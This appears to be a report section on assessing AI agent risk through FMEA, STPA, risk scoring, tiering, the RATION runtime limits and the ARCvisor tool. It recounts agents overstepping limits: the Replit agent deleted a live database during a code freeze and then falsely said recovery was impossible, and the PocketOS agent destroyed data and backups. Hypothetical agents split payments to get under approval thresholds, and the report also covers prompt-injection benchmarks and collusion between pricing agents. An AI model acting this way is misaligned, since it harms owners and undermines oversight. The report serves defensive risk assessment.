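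The more serious limitation is that the lists mostly omit harms that involve no attacker. There are some exceptions. Google's rogue actions include an agent that emails the wrong "Mike", and one of OWASP's definitions of misaligned behaviour requires no malicious input, although another in the same guide attributes the behaviour to attackers. OWASP also files the Replit database deletion under supply chain attacks, though its own account mentions no attacker. A team that follows these lists may come across accidental failures, but it won't search for them systematically. It has to derive those risks separately, starting from the mistakes an agent can make when everyone involved is honest.

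## Deriving risks from errors and from agents working together

An agent can do serious damage with no attacker involved. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, a company that sells data-security products, lists 188 such cases. These cases show that the problem is real, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

### Errors by a single agent

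The smallest errors occur within one tool call. IMDA describes agents that call a nonexistent tool, choose the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, cites a 2024 study in which, when a request left out a required detail, models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it. If a customer with two recent orders asks for "a refund on my order", such an agent might pick one. Newer models may do this less often, but an assessor should still ask what the agent does when a detail is missing.

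An agent can also fail when every tool works. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) concerns agents that support manufacturing decisions. To find which of eight cycles has the most wear, an agent has to check all eight and compare the results. It can skip one, attach a reading to the wrong cycle or misapply the rule. Testing only the tools would not reveal these errors.

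Other errors begin with the plan. An agent may misread what the user wants, or take an irreversible step before it has the information to justify that step. An early mistake can also lead to a larger one, as in IMDA's example, where an invented inventory figure later results in orders for far too much stock.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually.

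The account by SaaStr describes the configuration in enough detail to show why one bad command could do so much damage.

| Configuration fact | What it made possible | Replit's response |
|---|---|---|
| Development and live data shared one database | A command issued during development could delete customer data | Separate databases, with the agent restricted to development by default |
| The freeze existed only as an instruction, including eleven warnings in capital letters | Nothing outside the model blocked the command | A planning-only mode, which SaaStr doubts would truly enforce a freeze |
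| The agent could not read Replit's documentation on backups | It gave false information about recovery | Access to the documentation and a one-click restore |

The shared database mattered most, because with separate databases the same command would have deleted only test data. SaaStr admits it never imagined that the test and live databases were the same, and an inventory should establish whether they are. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data only through a read-only copy. Replit also instructs users to check that their app has no other database connection, and an assessor should check this too.

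When Lemkin questioned the agent, its answer was that it had panicked. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's account of its reasoning may not reflect the process that led to the action. The configuration is better evidence because someone can check it.

A similar deletion in April 2026 was harder to undo. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had a token with broad permissions, that the hosting service accepted the deletion without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. An inventory that recorded only whether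 backups existed would not have shown the shared volume.

### FMEA: how each part can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for finding weaknesses in a system before they cause failures. A team lists the system's parts and asks how each could fail, what effect the failure would have, how anyone would notice it, and what would prevent it.

Suppose the online shop's support agent from the previous section makes one call to the payment system, giving an order number and a refund amount.

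| Part | Possible failure | Effect | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reading of the email | Treats a request for an exchange as a request for a refund | The customer gets no replacement | The customer writes again | Ask the customer to confirm |
| Order number | Belongs to the customer's other order | The shop refunds the wrong purchase | The returned item doesn't match the order | Compare the order with the return |
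| Amount | The model invents it | The shop pays too much or too little | The refund differs from the price paid | Let the payment system calculate it |
| Payment system | Pays, but times out before confirming | The agent tries again and pays twice | One order has two refunds | Reject duplicate refunds |

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI and extends it beyond software to organisational causes, such as unclear rules about when to escalate a problem, because these affect whether anyone notices and contains a technical failure.

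FMEA suits a team that already has an inventory, since the inventory lists most of the parts that FMEA examines. Its weakness is that it examines those parts one at a time. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 software repositories and found that failures rarely stayed within one component. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against FMEA for a similar reason.

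FMEA can also help a team sort failures after deployment. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted FMEA's severity ratings for an early-stage system that performs audit work. They ran the system 220 times on synthetic documents, some with planted errors. Fixed rules sent 10,210 less severe findings to automated tracking and 243 critical ones to human investigators.

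That would save reviewers a lot of work, but the monitors could not tell the documents with planted errors from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues attribute this to faults in the connections between the system's stages, which masked the smaller errors. A team in this position should repair the connections first, and should not treat a short list of critical findings as evidence that the agent's work is accurate.

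### STPA: when an action is unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with the losses an organisation wants to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Analysts then diagram who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back, identify unsafe actions, and work out what could cause them.

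For the refund call, the losses might be that the shop pays money it doesn't owe or that a customer never receives money they are owed. An analyst using STPA asks four questions about the same call.

| When is the refund unsafe if the agent... | Example | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| makes it? | The customer's bank has already reversed the payment | Check for a reversal first |
| withholds it? | The agent tells the customer the money is coming but never makes the call | Send that message only after the payment system confirms |
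| mistimes it? | The agent pays before the warehouse has inspected the returned item | Wait for the warehouse's report |
| stops too soon? | The customer paid with two cards and the agent refunds only one | Keep the case open until the total is correct |

In the warehouse example, the agent understands the email and enters the correct order and amount, and the payment goes through. The FMEA table above would not reveal the problem because none of the four parts it lists has failed. STPA reveals it because the analyst asks what the agent needs to know before it acts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems in general, that a loss can occur while every component is operating properly.

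The question about withheld actions is easy to neglect, because most security reviews look for harmful things an agent might do. In *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents comply with set procedures, 58% of failed checks were required tool calls that the agent never made, while 20% were forbidden calls. These shares depend partly on how many checks of each kind the benchmark contains, but they are a good reason to look for withheld actions.

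#### What STPA has found in LLM agents

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied STPA to a simple calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues.

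Doshi and colleagues list what each affected person values, use those values to define the losses to prevent, and turn the losses into rules that software outside the LLM can enforce. One rule blocks emails containing information that should be kept from the recipient. Another requires the agent to email every attendee after changing an event, because failing to do so would be unsafe. They checked the rules in a mathematical model of the system. The checker quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none within the limits of its search when they were in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result is promising, but they have not yet tested the rules on a running agent, and the privacy rule works only if the appointment is correctly labelled as private.

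Carlucci and colleagues used STPA on a larger system, a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe action they identified is stopping the agent only after it has produced harmful output. A slow approval procedure or a delayed alert could cause this even if the off switch worked. They also question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is adequate for an agent that acts quickly. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds, so monitoring with a 30-minute delay could have helped only with the recovery.

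Carlucci and colleagues also applied the related functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which looks for ways ordinary variation can weaken a well-designed system. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently. A company may also upgrade the model overnight while its monitors remain calibrated to the old one. The researchers had no operational data, so these are risks for a company to check in its own systems, not observed failures.

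### When agents work together

Australia's Gradient Institute published the report by Reid and colleagues with support from the Australian government. The report covers "governed" systems, in which one organisation controls how all the agents are configured and deployed. Reid and colleagues identify six main failure modes and illustrate each with an invented case.

| Failure mode | How it happens | Example |
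|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Agents accept an earlier agent's error and build on it | One agent reads 10,500 units as 105,000, and others order materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks |
| Communication failures | Agents interpret a message differently | An engineering agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and a publicity agent announces that residents can use power normally |
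| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share a blind spot | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's mistakes | A panel of agents adopts the first agent's poor marketing plan |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent fails to account for what others know or will do | One agent orders extra stock while another raises prices and destroys demand |
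| Mixed motives | Agents pursue goals that conflict | An inventory agent splits an order into $9,999 purchases to avoid an approval limit that a cash-flow agent set at $10,000 |

An assessor can find some of these risks in the inventory. For example, if an agent and the agent that reviews its work use the same model, the review is less independent than it looks. Monoculture collapse can occur even if the agents never communicate, whereas conformity bias depends on them seeing one another's answers. Having agents vote separately would therefore help with conformity bias but not with weaknesses they share.

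IMDA, citing the Gradient Institute's work, describes several overlapping problems. Miscoordination occurs when agents interpret the same task differently, and conflict occurs when they optimise for different goals. Collusion occurs when agents appear to coordinate without being told to. For example, competing companies' pricing agents might observe one another's prices and settle on higher ones. An assessor who looks only at agents inside the organisation would miss this. Researchers have studied such collusion in older pricing algorithms and are now studying it in LLM agents.

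IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for the unmanaged spread of agents, which a registry helps to control. Sprawl can leave old and new agents incompatible, and staff may not know where an agent came from.

#### Two agents that pass separately

IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is $100 and the shop owes a customer $150. Tested alone, the support agent correctly offers $150 and the revenue-protection agent correctly blocks a refund of that size. When they work together, the support agent promises the customer $150 and the revenue-protection agent blocks the payment, so the customer receives nothing.

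The support agent might then try two refunds of $75. Both pass, and the customer gets the right amount, but the threshold no longer protects the shop from large refunds. Neither separate test would reveal this, because the support agent was never blocked in its own test and the other test included no split payments. The shop could apply the threshold to the total for each order and have a person make the final decision in disputed cases.

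Using several agents can also reduce risk. IMDA notes that an organisation can give each specialised agent narrower permissions, and Reid and colleagues point out that combining several agents' answers can correct individual errors. The assessor must therefore examine the particular arrangement, including which agents can overrule others and what each agent does after a refusal.

#### Staged testing and valid evidence

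Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages that gradually increase the possible harm. The shop could begin with simple simulations, then connect both agents to an isolated copy of its payment system. It could then run a pilot with a few customers and extra supervision, and finally deploy the agents fully while continuing to monitor them. If the results of two stages disagree, the team should find out why before continuing. A successful pilot can be misleading, because the extra supervisors may resolve coordination problems that would reappear without them.

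At each stage, the team should ask whether its evidence is valid, meaning that it supports the conclusion the team wants to draw. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | Question for the two refund agents |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the tests include blocked, split and repeated refunds? |
| Criterion | Do good test results predict fewer real payment errors? |
| Construct | Does the measure capture coordination, or only how often the agents express agreement? |
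| External | Will the agents behave the same way with real customers? |
| Consequential | Who suffers if the shop relies on the tests and they are wrong? |

To allow for the gap between a simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated cases fail and the team chooses a factor of five, it should plan for a 10% failure rate. The team chooses the factor by judging how realistic the simulation is. This method doesn't work for failures that never appeared in testing, because their observed rate is zero and multiplying it still gives zero. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues advise deliberately disrupting the simulation, for example by making one agent or tool malfunction.

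### Cost, expertise and simple checklists

STPA needs no special software, and Google, which teaches it to its engineers, describes it as a "paper and pencil method". But it is time-consuming. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios that might lead to a loss. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the company's engineers discuss adapting the method to be more practical for commercial software.

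Deciding what counts as part of the system and which losses matter also takes judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly produce different lists of hazards from the same sources. The team should record its assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them.

Language models can do some of this analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) finds them effective at working through STPA's questions. For FMEA, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that they speed up the writing but give inconsistent estimates of severity, frequency and ease of detection. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) adds that the tools have hazards of their own, such as emailing a report that still contains unresolved errors. Letting a model suggest failures is reasonable if someone who knows the system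 checks the list and looks for omissions.

Many agents need much less analysis. Before letting its agent handle a type of IT request, Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, asked how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. These questions are enough for password resets. A short checklist is generally enough when an agent works alone, staff can easily reverse its actions, and one mistake cannot affect many people.

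For other agents, a sensible compromise is to ask STPA's four questions about each costly or irreversible action. An agent with three such actions would need only 12 answers. A full analysis makes more sense when several agents share control of something important, such as payments or medical care. None of these studies compares how many risks a checklist, FMEA and STPA each find in the same agent, so this division is based on effort and potential harm.

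Even a short checklist should be answered by checking the actual configuration. Before the Replit incident, Lemkin could have answered in good faith that a mistake during development would not affect live data, because he did not know that the development and live databases were the same.

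## Scoring risks and sorting agents into tiers

A team that looks for risks in an agent's capabilities, possible attacks and ordinary mistakes may find dozens. It can decide which to treat first by scoring each one for impact and likelihood. The team can also use similar scoring to sort agents, or the tasks they perform, into tiers with different levels of supervision.

### What raises impact and likelihood

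Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026, lists five factors that affect impact and five that affect likelihood.

| Affects | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Domain and use case | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
| Impact | Access to sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| Impact | Access to external systems | Uses only internal or isolated tools | Sends data to other companies' systems |
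| Impact | Scope of actions | Reads a database | Changes the database |
| Impact | Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails outsiders |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Likelihood | Access to external systems | Reads a knowledge base kept by trusted staff | Reads the open web |
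| Likelihood | Outside operation | The organisation builds and runs it | A vendor runs it and reveals little |
| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent works through a fixed sequence | Several agents decide together and hand over tasks |

Access to external systems appears twice because data can travel in both directions. An agent that only sends nightly stock figures to a supplier could leak data or overload the supplier's system, but a stranger has little chance of manipulating it. An agent that can only read and label customers' emails is easy to manipulate but can do little damage. The online shop's support agent reads and replies to strangers' emails, so external access should raise both of its scores.

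IMDA doesn't assign points or weights to these factors. The factors also describe the agent as a whole, while each entry in a risk register needs its own score. For example, an agent that schedules meetings and emails clients can cancel a wrong meeting more easily than it can recall a wrong email, so reversibility matters mainly when scoring the email risk. The factors are therefore most useful as considerations when scoring each risk. IMDA also advises weighing an agent's risks against its benefits, since a fixed workflow may suit some tasks better.

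### Scales and thresholds

Khoo and colleagues recommend rating impact from minimal to catastrophic and likelihood from very rare to very likely, each on a five-point scale. Their criteria for likelihood include how easily someone could reproduce a failure and how much access an attacker would need.

Words such as "catastrophic" mean different things to different people, so each level of a scoring scale needs an example. *Recursive Governance* gives examples for a ten-point impact scale. An agent that only looks up information scores 1, one whose recommendations inform an important human decision scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. The business owner assigns the score and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it, which makes it harder for a team to score its own project leniently.

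The organisation then applies its relevance threshold. For Researcher, the web-research agent from the ARC paper, nine of the 28 scored entries meet the minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The table shows how many would remain at other thresholds.

| Minimum impact | Minimum likelihood | Risks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 (published threshold) | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
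| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |

Most of these changes make little difference, but raising the minimum likelihood to 5 removes five risks, more than half of the total. All five score 4 for likelihood, and four of them also score 4 for impact, including unqualified medical, legal or financial advice and errors that spread from one agent to the next. Even a minimum of 4 could remove most of them if the assessor scored likelihood slightly lower, because the company's lower cut-off of 3 applies only to impact.

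A team under pressure could therefore halve its work by changing one number. The organisation should set the threshold before anyone sees the scores. *Do I Need the Cloud?* similarly fixed the boundaries between its risk tiers before testing and did not adjust them to improve the results.

Another problem is that some of the scores assume controls are already in place. Khoo and colleagues give the use of a compromised model an impact of 3 but a likelihood of only 1, because Researcher uses verified models from trusted providers. This puts the risk below the threshold, so the team doesn't have to adopt the register's control for it, which is to use only models from verified and trusted developers. If a later developer switched to an unvetted model, the low score would be wrong. It is safer to score each risk twice, first without controls to decide which controls the agent needs, and then with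 them to estimate the residual risk.

### Rare but catastrophic risks

A rule that requires both likelihood and impact to reach a minimum score drops any risk that is unlikely enough, however severe it would be. The table compares the published threshold with two alternatives for a hypothetical agent that pays a company's invoices. One multiplies the scores, and the other adds an override that keeps any risk with an impact of 5.

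| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Both minimums | Product of at least 12 | Both minimums, or impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays an invoice twice | 3 | 4 | Keep | Keep (12) | Keep |
| Leaks every supplier's bank details | 5 | 3 | Drop | Keep (15) | Keep |
| Empties the company's account | 5 | 1 | Drop | Drop (5) | Keep |
| Files an invoice in the wrong folder | 1 | 5 | Drop | Drop (5) | Drop |

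Multiplying impact by likelihood helps only a little. A cut-off of 12 keeps every combination that the published threshold keeps and adds only two, an impact of 4 or 5 with a likelihood of 3. Emptying the account and misfiling an invoice also get the same score, so no cut-off could keep one and drop the other. The numbers on these scales only show rank, so an impact of 5 may be more than five times as bad as an impact of 1.

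The override solves this problem and adds little work. It would add none for Researcher, because that agent has no risks with an impact of 5, and multiplication would leave the same nine risks. The override could require only that a named senior person decide whether the company accepts the risk, rather than trigger every possible control. But a team could avoid the override by scoring a catastrophe as 4, so the definition of 5 has to be clear.

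The same problem arises when an organisation scores whole agents. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) scores a system from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, how far harm could spread and how often its decision policy changes. It proposes extra mandatory controls for systems with a weighted average of 2.5 or more. With equal weights, a system that scored 3, the worst score, on both reversibility and spread, 2 on autonomy and 1 on policy changes would average 2.25 and not be subject to those controls. Institutions can choose different weights, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

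*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which is separate from the GovTech framework with the same acronym, avoids this with an override. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. It also uses an average to separate low from medium risk, but under the published rules the average can't change the result, because a single 2 already makes an agent medium, and if every score is 1, the average is also 1. Apart from a separate check on autonomy, the highest score decides the tier.

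This override is cautious but crude. Long-term memory scores 3 by itself, so an agent that only remembers each employee's preferred date format would be in the top tier with agents that execute payments. If most agents end up there, regulators can no longer use the tier to decide which to examine first. An override limited to severe or irreversible harm would be more useful.

### How Dayos sorts IT requests

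Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's case study, replaced its ticketing software with an agent that handles every internal IT request. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on its three questions about severity, reversibility and human review. The scores determined the request type's tier, which set how much autonomy the agent had.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical requests | What the agent may do |
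|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolve the request with the user's confirmation; no engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Diagnosing failed connections, correcting data mappings | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
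| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

The system's best feature is that it sorts tasks instead of the whole agent. If Dayos had given the whole agent one tier based on the most dangerous request, engineers would still be resetting passwords themselves. The questions leave out likelihood, which is reasonable for a new agent because the company has little evidence about how often the agent will fail.

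The boundary between tiers is less convincing. Access requests are in tier 1 and permission changes are in tier 3, although granting access usually means changing a permission. The case study doesn't explain the difference. An administrator can revoke access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but cannot take back information that person has already read. An assessor should therefore ask whether both the action and its consequences can be reversed.

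The agent also judges the urgency and complexity of each ticket, so it could treat a dangerous request as a routine one. Permissions should enforce the tiers. If the agent has no credentials for security settings, a misclassified ticket can't lead to a security change. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licensing costs, which shows that the system is practical, but it gives no error rates, so the case doesn't show whether the tiers are in the right place.

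MSD, the pharmaceutical company, sorts whole agents into five levels of agency to decide how much review each needs. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the top need an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. A large organisation could use both MSD's levels to allocate reviewers' time and Dayos's tiers to limit what each agent does alone.

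### The case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. A relevance threshold is a matrix with only two ratings. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyses the mathematics of risk matrices and finds serious faults.

One limitation of risk matrices is poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%, and it can give very different risks the same rating. The priorities that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest for seven common types of LLM deployment have this weakness, because five are "high", one is "medium-high" and one is "medium". They intend these as starting points, but a security team with five high-priority systems would still have to decide which to deal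 with first.

Matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one failure has a 1% chance each year of costing $10 million, and another has a 50% chance each year of costing $50,000. The expected annual losses are $100,000 and $25,000. A company might reasonably score the first as impact 5 and likelihood 1, and the second as impact 3 and likelihood 4. Both the published threshold and multiplying the scores would rank the second failure above the first, although its expected loss is only a quarter as large.

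Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe risks tend to be rare and minor ones common, because the resulting decisions can be worse than random. Agents may well fit this pattern, since they often make wrong tool calls but rarely cause the loss of a live database.

Defenders of risk matrices argue that the discussion is often more useful than the rating. To agree on a score, a developer and a compliance officer have to say what they think could happen and why, and a reviewer can later challenge their reasons. Without the matrix, they might make the decision without explaining it. This is a good reason to hold the discussion, but it doesn't justify using the scores to divide a budget.

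Assessors may not reveal their real reasons for a score. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the differences remained large even after long reflection. Ball and Watt traced them to beliefs and worldviews that assessors seldom acknowledged. A written reason for each score is therefore essential, but it may not capture everything behind the judgement. Cox advises using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements they contain, which a team can do while still scoring risks.

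### How far assessors agree about agents

Researchers have tested parts of the scoring process for agents, but none of the following studies asked several people to score every risk of one deployed agent.

*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assigned 6,108 tools a risk level from 1 to 5. Three language models proposed the levels, and the researchers reviewed the largest disagreements. A human expert then rated 150 of the tools without seeing the results. The expert chose the same level for 60% of them and came within one level for 77.3%. Weighted kappa was 0.362, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

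This agreement is too low for a threshold where a single point can decide whether a risk receives any treatment. The larger disagreements were mainly about tools whose descriptions left unclear what access they had to personal, financial or health data. The expert rated these tools more cautiously. A complete inventory would settle some of those cases before scoring began.

People seem to agree more when they judge a specific action. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), repeated human ratings of completed tool calls matched exactly 91.5% of the time on a scale from 0 to 3. But agreement is easier if most calls are plainly harmless. These raters could also see what the agent had done, whereas an assessor has to predict it.

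Giving assessors the same evidence may also make their ratings more consistent. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates agents' maturity, not their risk. The overall level stayed the same in all eight cases where only the panel changed, but in just 11 of the 22 where the dossier of evidence changed too. Eight cases are very few, but the result supports giving every assessor the same inventory.

Assessors may also struggle to keep impact and likelihood apart. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.914 between experts' ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm from AI responses, and suggests that the experts relied on a general impression of risk. They rated chatbot responses rather than agents' actions, but the same habit would make a two-dimensional matrix little better than a single scale. A team could try scoring the likelihood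 of every risk before considering any impacts.

Even close agreement wouldn't prove that the scores were right. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of LLM risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no more than they would by chance. Experts ranked the exploitation of MCP tool interfaces 7th, but it came 16th in the incident data. Incident records omit unreported incidents, so the experts may be right. An organisation should still revise its likelihood scores as it records incidents of its own.

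### Limits based on past behaviour

An organisation can reduce its reliance on judgement by measuring what an agent does. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) describe software that tracks an agent's actions during a task and intervenes when they exceed set limits. They argue that checking each action separately isn't enough, because an agent can cause harm by repeating a permitted one. For example, an agent with permission to restart a service could keep it offline by restarting it constantly.

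RATION works in four steps:

1. **Classify the tools.** A language model labels a tool "write/execute" if it changes data or triggers an interaction with a third party.
2. **Calibrate the limits.** RATION groups past tasks by type and measures the total tool calls, write/execute calls and tokens (small pieces of text) that each task used. It sets each limit at the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks, so about 5% of those runs would have exceeded it.
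3. **Add the user's constraints.** A language model extracts rules from the request, such as the permitted recipient of an email or a maximum payment.
4. **Check every call.** Software with fixed rules blocks any call that breaks the user's constraints or uses a tool outside the approved list for that type of task. If a call would exceed a behavioural limit, the software holds it, asks the agent to reconsider and raises the limit by half.

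Suppose past invoice tasks rarely needed more than four write/execute calls. RATION would challenge the fifth call, then raise the limit to six, so an agent that persisted could continue. This avoids blocking a legitimate task that is unusually long, but it also makes the limit easier to get past.

Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without → with RATION | Tasks completed under attack, without → with RATION |
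|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% |

None of the 13 other defences tested had both fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks than RATION on any benchmark. RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In one test, a missing web page led the agent to take unsafe steps, such as probing addresses it had not been asked to visit, in 83.3% of runs without a defence and in none with RATION.

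Most of the protection came from the user's constraints and the approved tool lists, and the limits based on past behaviour added less. On AgentDyn, the constraints reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%, and the tool lists reduced them to 5.9%. The behavioural limits reduced them to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. On DTap's telecom tasks, the behavioural limits prevented no additional attacks. The exact percentile used to set these limits made little difference. A company adopting this approach should therefore put most of its effort into the constraints and tool lists.

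Attackers who designed their messages to defeat RATION succeeded in up to 15.7% of the telecom tests, mainly by exploiting tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. Restoring the trusted descriptions before each run cut the highest success rate to 1.2%. The main tests used GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, which are no longer the latest models, and all ran in simulated or isolated environments. Many of the researchers work for Perplexity, an AI company, so a test by an outside group on live business systems would be valuable.

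RATION's behavioural limits measure how unusual an agent's activity is, not how much harm it could do. A calendar entry and a transfer of the company's entire balance each count as one write/execute call. The limits also depend on the agent's past behaviour having been acceptable. If the asset manager's agent had regularly emailed people without consent, RATION could have treated that number of emails as normal. A company could use these limits to control repeated actions, but it would still need impact scores to decide which single actions require a person's approval.

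## Automated assessment and testing in simulated environments

Few organisations have enough experts to score dozens of risks by hand for every agent they run. Language models can draft much of the assessment, and tests in simulated environments can show whether the agent behaves as the assessment predicts.

### How ARCvisor works

Foo and colleagues designed ARCvisor, their open-source web tool for applying the ARC Framework, for people without cybersecurity training. An assessment has six steps.

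| Step | Who or what does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the agent | The user fills in a form, or GPT-5.1 Codex reads a code repository | A written description, which the user edits or approves |
| 2. Select capabilities | GPT-4.1 mini | Ticked boxes, which the user corrects |
| 3. Look up risks | Fixed rules in a machine-readable register | Every risk attached to the agent's components, design and capabilities |
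| 4. Score the risks | GPT-5.1 | Impact and likelihood out of 5, with reasons that the user can edit |
| 5. Look up controls | The user sets thresholds and the register supplies the controls | Recommended controls for the risks above the thresholds |
| 6. Finish the report | The user | A document listing controls in place, controls planned and residual risks |

Only the lookups follow fixed rules, so two teams that tick the same boxes and use the same version of the register get the same list of risks. The description, the ticked boxes and the scores depend on a model's output and on how carefully the user checks it.

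A missed capability is harder to catch than a wrong score, which is fairly easy to spot because it appears on screen with a reason. For example, if the model missed the online shop's refund tool and left "business transactions" unticked, ARCvisor would omit the risk that the agent exceeds its authorised limits, so the user would have no score to question.

Giving ARCvisor the code doesn't fully solve this. In a large repository, ARCvisor prioritises files by type and by references to key capabilities, so it may miss a relevant file. The code also may not show permissions set inside a remote service. The user should therefore check the ticked boxes against the agent's inventory.

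### What the pilot can show

Foo and colleagues tried ARCvisor on real agents that their organisation was considering deploying. Staff from governance and engineering teams used the tool and then answered a survey. They rated its usability 4.8 out of 5 and its accuracy 4.4. Every participant said it took less than half the time of a manual assessment. One reported that it had missed a capability of his system. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

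The pilot is reasonable evidence that staff can use the tool and that it saves them time, although they worked for the organisation that built it. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because the rating measures how far users agreed with the output, and nobody had prepared an independent list of the correct risks. The only survey question about coverage was whether ARCvisor had found the "intuitively obvious" risks, but such a tool is most valuable for finding risks its users would have missed. The participant who noticed the missing capability knew his own system well, and someone who had overlooked that capability might have given ARCvisor the top rating.

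Foo and colleagues also see early signs of greater consistency, but the pilot did not measure consistency. To measure it, several teams would have to assess the same agent separately. Having experts list the agent's risks before they see ARCvisor's output would also give a much better measure of accuracy. Foo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and plan larger studies.

### Other tools and their evaluations

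The only comparable tool that Foo and colleagues found was Repello's *Agent Wiz*, which applies fixed rules and model judgement in the reverse order from ARCvisor. Fixed rules extract a graph of the agents, tools and connections from the code, and an OpenAI model then uses MAESTRO to write a threat report. The graph is therefore repeatable, but the list of threats depends on the model. Foo and colleagues criticise Agent Wiz for omitting safety risks and recommending no technical controls. Its documentation reports no evaluation. A team could still use the graph to check the boxes in ARCvisor.

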